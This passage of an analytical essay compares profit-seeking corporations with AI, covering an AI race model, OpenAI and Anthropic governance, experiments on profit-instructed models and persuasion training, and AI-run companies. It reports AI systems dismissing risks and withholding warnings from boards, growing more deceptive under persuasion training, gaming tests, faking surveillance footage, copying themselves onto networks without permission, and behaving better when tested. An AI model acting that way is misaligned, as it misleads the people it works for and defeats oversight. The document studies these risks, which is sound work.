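The analogy with corporations illustrates well that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. Volkswagen employed thousands of intelligent engineers, yet it sold about 11 million diesel cars with software designed to cheat emissions tests. A company's intelligence can serve a goal that most of the people in it would reject if asked directly. This doesn't prove that an AI would be unkind, but it removes a common reason for assuming that any sufficiently intelligent system would be kind.

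The analogy can also support a warning where companies and AI share the mechanism that causes the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to any system, whether made up of people or software, that meets its conditions and keeps optimising an incomplete goal. The history of profit-seeking also shows that results can look good for decades, that people who know about the harm can keep quiet, and that those who benefit from the goal can resist changing it. AI developers have good reason to look for these problems before anyone gets hurt.

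Companies may be a poor guide to how AI systems will behave, because the two get their goals differently. Profit is a single number that doesn't include kindness, whereas a model can learn from a vast number of examples of what people value. Grace compares this to drawing faces. An AI that has learned from many photographs almost never leaves out the nose, which a child drawing from memory may forget. Trained AI systems might likewise leave out less of what people care about than profit does.

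Jenner and Treutlein object that copying existing faces is much easier than doing better than any human example. They are more concerned about training that rewards whatever looks good to people. If an AI guards a building and its trainers judge it by the camera footage, it would score just as well by faking the footage as by keeping burglars out. DuPont also benefited from controlling what others could see, but it could have known exactly what was in the tap water and still done nothing. With AI, training itself may produce the wish to deceive. The record of companies doesn't show which of these influences on an AI's goals will be stronger.

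### Miles's three conclusions

The people Miles describes draw three different conclusions from the analogy. Some decide that corporations are the real threat. Kuipers (2012) comes close to this view in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*. He considered the risk of robots taking over the world very small, and thought people had overlooked corporations as artificial agents already among them. The evidence about PFOA and nursing homes is good reason to control companies more tightly, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. Arbital calls it derailing to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligent AI is harmless or very unlikely. Even if corporations were abolished, governments would still have the strongest weapons.

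The conclusion that AI will turn out no worse than corporations have is the weakest, because it relies on our having survived alongside companies. Companies are slow, depend on people and have always faced somebody who could stop them, while an advanced AI optimiser might lack all of these limits. Grace's argument is more careful because she asks which limits matter and doesn't assume that AI will share them. Her comparison will deserve more weight if AI systems remain about as powerful as companies.

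Others conclude, most usefully, that society can use what it has learned from controlling companies to control AI. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) gives an example from criminal law. Courts had trouble deciding what a corporation intended, because it has no inner life. The law dealt with this partly through strict liability, which doesn't require proof of intent, and partly by treating what a company's employees collectively know as the company's knowledge. In 1987 an American appeals court applied this second rule to the Bank of New England, which had failed to report large cash withdrawals. Courts could similarly hold an AI's operator responsible for harm without deciding whether the AI meant to cause it.

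*How to Count AIs* goes further and proposes letting AI agents own property through a special kind of company. A court could then dissolve the company or freeze its money. One worry is that a misaligned AI might behave well while it collected resources, then turn on people once it had enough. The paper argues that such an AI would seek resources anyway, by less visible means. AI agents with property to lose might also defend the legal system that protected it and watch for misaligned agents among their own helpers.

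That could work for AI systems that a court can punish. A dishonest trading agent with $10 million in its account would have something to lose, and investigators could follow its payments. But the money would also let it buy computing power, hire people and gain political allies, as companies do. The law would have to limit what such agents could own while the courts were still strong enough to seize their assets.

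## Profit-seeking firms that build and use AI

Profit-seeking companies build most of the strongest AI systems and sell them to other companies. A developer afraid of falling behind may take too little care with a dangerous system. There is also a risk that a customer will tell a fairly safe system to put profit first.

### The race to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

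c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who succeeds when enmity is 0, but minds a rival's success as much as a disaster when it is 1. A company that cared only about its own profit, and expected to earn nothing if a rival won, would have an enmity of 1.

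Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's success, so it gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

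s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if µ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. With µ at 0.5, a team can gain more by dropping all its precautions than by being the most capable, and their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
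|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |

In this table, more teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information all make disaster more likely. A team that learns it is weak must take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind must take risks to stay ahead. The race is safer when skill counts for more. With µ at 2, two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capability take every precaution. But adding teams can make disaster less likely when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because a strong team is then more likely to win and has less need to take risks.

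Nobody knows µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single winner and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, but several AI companies now earn billions of dollars at the same time, and many of their customers will pay more for a system they can trust. Still, at least one leading developer describes its position in terms similar to the model's. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

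AI companies should still know some things about one another. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and agreements are the surest way out of the race.

### What one careful company could change

Companies can't do much about how far skill matters, but they can change how much they mind losing. If two teams know nothing about capabilities, µ is again 0.5, and both have an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.25. Now suppose one team stops minding who wins, and its rival knows this. Solving the model gives a safety level of 0.75 for that team and about 0.58 for its rival. The chance of disaster falls from 75 per cent to 38 per cent, partly because the rival no longer has to give up as much safety to win.

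The careful team still doesn't take every precaution. If it did, it would win only about one race in seventy and leave the rest to its less careful rival. Safety-minded developers often say they compete to keep less careful rivals from winning, and in the model this is a good reason. But even at 0.75, the careful team wins only two races in nine. Few investors would put up billions of dollars at those odds, so a company that wanted to behave this way would need some way to overrule its investors.

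### Who can overrule the investors

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have a mission beyond profit. Each is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This legal form would have helped Craigslist's founders, who lost in court partly because they had chosen an ordinary for-profit company. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public whom the company endangers can't. Both companies have therefore added a second body that is supposed to put the mission first.

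OpenAI began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26 per cent of the business but can appoint and remove all its directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A special share would preserve this power even if the Foundation sold its whole stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). A memorandum with California's attorney general also lets the Foundation's safety committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee steps in, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

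Anthropic gave a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust elects four of the seven directors. Its designers called it a "modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). As a safeguard for investors, a large majority of them could override the Trust, and the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. Fortune (2026) reported in June that such a majority could still end the Trust.

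Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 moved power from its investors to its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single new share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. A company owned by the seven founders holds this share, which brings in no money. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts the stake of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, at only about 2 per cent. Mowshowitz thinks that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

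| Late 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation chooses all of them | The Trust chooses four, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Financial interest of the mission body | Shares worth many billions of dollars | None |
| Who could weaken the arrangement | The company and the attorneys general, by changing their agreement | The founders and employees, acting together |

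In the race model, a trustee without shares has no financial reason to mind if a rival succeeds, but the Foundation holds equity in OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values that equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 1 per cent would cost the Foundation $1.4 billion, about 34 times what it gave in grants that year. Many of its directors also sit on the board of the business, and Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this conflict of interest. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 with no vote on the board of the business.

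The Foundation has more power than the Trust but less independence. Neither has yet publicly blocked an important release, so their strength is hard to judge. The Trust has also been slow to use its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that one of the Trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026. That left its directors with three seats out of six, and Amodei had the deciding vote in a tie. The post adds that the agreement governing the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check when others may dissolve the Trust. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that Anthropic's board must decide whether to release a dangerous model.

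Formal power can also fail when someone uses it. OpenAI's previous board had a clear legal right to fire Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". But most of the staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A later review found that the dispute was about a breakdown in trust, not safety. The episode still shows that a board can't keep a chief executive out for long if the company would collapse without him.

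*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, an ordinary for-profit company. It concludes that all three settle any conflict "in favor of financial interest", because AI costs so much that they must keep raising money. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic is willing to make real sacrifices for safety and plays this down to reassure investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company did warn investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic won't slow the advance of the most capable AI unless the whole industry does, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company.

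The race model predicts that refusal even without greed. The Foundation and the Trust can change what one company wants, but not how many rivals there are or what those rivals do. They may still be useful if governments or the companies agree on limits, because directors who don't answer to investors would find it easier to sign an agreement and keep it. But that independence could weaken. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of selling shares to the public, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to relax their agreement.

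### Telling an AI to maximise profit

A carefully built AI can still do harm if its user gives it a bad goal. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So of the MIT Sloan School of Management tested a goal that many companies might write without much thought. He had eight AI models review documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products with $85 million in annual revenue. Each document contained a possible warning and a reassuring explanation from one of the company's experts.

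In one document, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that four was still below the threshold for a report to the board. In another, near misses clustered on the night shift, and the plant's safety manager credited the staff there with being good at reporting them. The third was about a bathroom cleaner whose eye-irritation score fell on the line between two hazard classes.

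Each model was tested under three sets of instructions. In the first, it received only one of the documents and the company's policies. The second added a paragraph that began by making profitability the model's "primary objective" and warned against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones. The third used a longer version of this paragraph that spelled out the consequences of each mistake. Three documents, three sets of instructions, eight models and fifty repetitions of each combination made 3,600 trials. Three AI models, one of them also among the eight tested, judged whether each response had accepted the reassuring explanation.

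The short profit paragraph raised the share of responses that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and lowered the share that recommended telling the board from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent. At those rates, if a large company had a thousand borderline warnings like these in a year, its board would be told of 139 fewer. The longer paragraph had a somewhat smaller effect, with 66 per cent of responses recommending telling the board.

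The models mentioned the danger in more than 99 per cent of their written reasoning, with or without the profit goal. But with the goal, the share of trials in which they made a financial argument for caution, such as that an investigation would be cheaper than a lawsuit, fell from 56 to 46 per cent. The share in which they used profit to dismiss the risk rose from 24 to 36 per cent. They also rated the same facts as less severe when given the goal.

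So then removed the warning about unnecessary reports and tried other goals in a separate study of 3,240 trials on four models.

| Goal given to the AI | Change in the share dismissing the risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Maximise growth | +9.7 |
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 |
| Use sound business judgement | +7.2 |
| Profit and safety together | +6.4 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

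Growth and efficiency therefore had as much effect as profit, which fits the record of ministries that pursued tons of whale or grain rather than profit. Adding safety to profit seems to have helped little, though with this many trials the difference between profit alone and profit with safety could be chance.

So regards the safety result as evidence that the models weren't simply following orders. If they had been, he argues, a safety goal should have shifted their judgement as much as a profit goal did. But the result is also hard to reconcile with his claim that judgement moves in the direction of the goal, since models told to put safety first became no more cautious than models with no goal. Perhaps the models already prioritised safety unless given another goal.

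The experiment shows that one paragraph changed the models' responses, but it can't show that the profit-minded responses were wrong, because the documents have no correct answer. Every model reported obvious dangers, such as an immediate fire hazard, whatever its goal. The average also covers large differences between models. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed risks about 20 points more often under the profit goal, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 hardly changed. In a small follow-up, letting o4-mini reason for longer reduced its shift from about 20 points to 3.

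All eight models date from 2025 and were already old when So published in September 2026, which makes his figures a poor guide to the newest systems. Three of the eight resisted, so the fault is evidently not built into the technology, but a company can also pick whichever model suits it. Rivasseau (2026) reports in *I must delete the evidence* that, in other simulations, many AI agents would put a company's interests above the law, while some consistently refused.

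### Training an AI to win customers

So changed only the models' instructions. A company can go further and train a model on whatever sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for an audience of twenty simulated people. The audience compared two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful throughout.

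This is a small-scale example of selection, because the training rewarded a lie only when it happened to win. The table gives the percentage of messages with each fault before and after the second kind of training.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Campaign message contains disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
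| Post contains disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Post encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6 per cent more disinformation in Qwen's posts. In absolute terms, disinformation rose from about one post in sixty to one in twenty-one. Most of the other faults were also rare at first and became slightly more common.

The "bargain" in the title, success in exchange for honesty, also did not appear in every test, although success and dishonesty rose together in most of them. Qwen's misleading sales pitches became 40 per cent more common, yet it won only 50.5 per cent of its contests against the untrained version. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation.

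The gains carried over to real people. In a test with human readers, 56 per cent preferred product descriptions from the trained Llama model to the originals. But neither the simulated shoppers nor the human readers ever received the product, so they couldn't find out whether the descriptions were accurate. A shop that trained its AI on returns and repeat purchases as well as first sales might get a more honest one. A political campaign has less chance to do this, because voters can't reverse their choice right after an election.

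### When prices restrain a misaligned AI

Some discipline could come from the market itself. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether prices might stop an AI from wasting its owner's resources. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, imagines firms that each hand their computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent can use it for productive work or divert it to something the owner doesn't want, such as passing performance tests without writing working software. It cares about two things and maximises

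m × profit + test score

where m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep once it allows for disasters.

If agents everywhere divert capacity, firms have less useful AI work for their employees to build on, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each unit of useful AI work more profitable. For example, if labour and AI contribute equally to production, a 19 per cent cut in useful AI capacity lowers wages by 10 per cent and makes an extra unit of useful work about 11 per cent more profitable. Since the agent cares about profit, it then has more reason to return to useful work.

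The restraint can fail if diversion also makes a general disaster more likely. Suppose diversion raises the chance of losing half of all output from zero to 20 per cent. Then m falls from 1 to 0.9, which cancels the 11 per cent gain. A disaster doesn't lower the agent's test score, so diversion becomes relatively more attractive, and more diversion raises the risk further. An economy can therefore settle into a state where agents divert little and useful work pays well, or one where they divert a lot because everybody expects the profits from useful work to disappear.

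Each owner ignores how its AI adds to the common risk, so firms may buy too much AI capacity. Pinter finds the opposite can happen with two industries. If device makers use more AI and produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which can draw the software industry's AI back to useful work. A tax on AI could therefore help in one industry and do harm in another.

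Similarly, if every firm spends more on checking AI agents, useful work expands, wages rise, and honest work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. Pinter gets a better result when firms jointly move some of their spending from buying capacity to checking what that capacity does. The race model also supports a joint shift, because a company that shifts alone loses ground to the others.

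To judge how large the danger is, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central estimates place the economy in the state with little diversion, at least for now. This is very weak evidence, and he presents it only as an exploration.

More basically, prices can restrain only an agent that cares about profit. An agent that cared only about its test score would divert everything, however profitable honest work became. And an agent that cares a great deal about profit may be the kind that So studied. Pinter's market protects the owner from the AI but doesn't protect people harmed by the owner's business, since in his model a firm that profits from polluting is putting its AI to good use.

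The main restraint also works through falling wages, so it depends on people working alongside AI and fails if AI replaces them.

### Companies that AI agents run

*How to Count AIs* focuses on a legal problem, which is that a court can't punish an AI it can't identify. In its example, someone asks an AI to speed up their home internet. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and enlists cheaper agents from another developer. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one did it.

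The remedy is the A-corp mentioned earlier, a company that people would own and AI agents would run. It could act only through a secure digital certificate, so every contract or payment could be traced to a human owner. The AI in charge could give its helpers narrower permissions, much as a manager gives a clerk a spending limit. The agents would need the company's money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have a reason to avoid fines and to share control only with agents they trusted. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money.

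The certificate is the stronger half of the idea because it would help with fraud and accidents even if nothing else in the proposal worked, as long as the law required companies to use it. The claim about selection is weaker because an A-corp with a large reserve could keep behaving badly for years, as rich companies do.

If selection does work and only the most coherent A-corps survive, the public may lose whatever protection it gets from firms that pursue their goals badly. The surviving A-corps would be closer than any existing company to the single-minded firm that Stross and Chiang described. An A-corp with little property would also be unable to pay court judgments against it. Lawmakers could require it to carry insurance, as they might with a small chemical plant, and an insurer could at least inspect its software.

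### The brakes that leave with the staff

Replacing employees with AI would remove some restraints on a company and leave others in place. Fines, taxes and competition would still reduce its profits, its owners could still sell their shares, and Delaware law would still require its directors to be human. But directors can act only on the information they receive, and an AI told to maximise profit may pass on fewer warnings than employees would.

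If AI replaced a company's employees, outsiders would lose more than the board would, because employees can expose wrongdoing. An employee of 3M told the regulator about PFOA, and a lawyer at DuPont wrote down what he thought of it. An AI agent might also report a crime, but the company chooses the model and can switch to one that doesn't. Prosecutors would have fewer people to threaten with prison, since the remaining managers could say, often truthfully, that they never saw the decision.

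Employees can also stop a company by quitting. OpenAI's staff showed the strength of this power in 2023, though they used it to bring back a chief executive rather than restrain one. Anthropic's employees hold special shares that let them vote on certain matters. If AI takes over most of the research, as the company hopes, fewer people will hold those votes, and a threat to resign will matter less.

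However, AI staff can be easier to examine than human staff, because a tester can give them the same decision many times, with and without a profit target. Nobody could have rerun DuPont's 1984 meeting this way to find out what would have made its managers stop using PFOA. The researcher So ran a similar test on eight AI models and estimates that repeating all 3,600 trials would cost about $123. A regulator or an insurer could test a company's AI in the same way before the company put it in charge of a plant. Models sometimes recognise a test and behave better in it, so inspectors would need to check the results against records of what the AI did at work. They would also need the company's real instructions to the AI, and a company with something to hide would have good reason to supply different ones.
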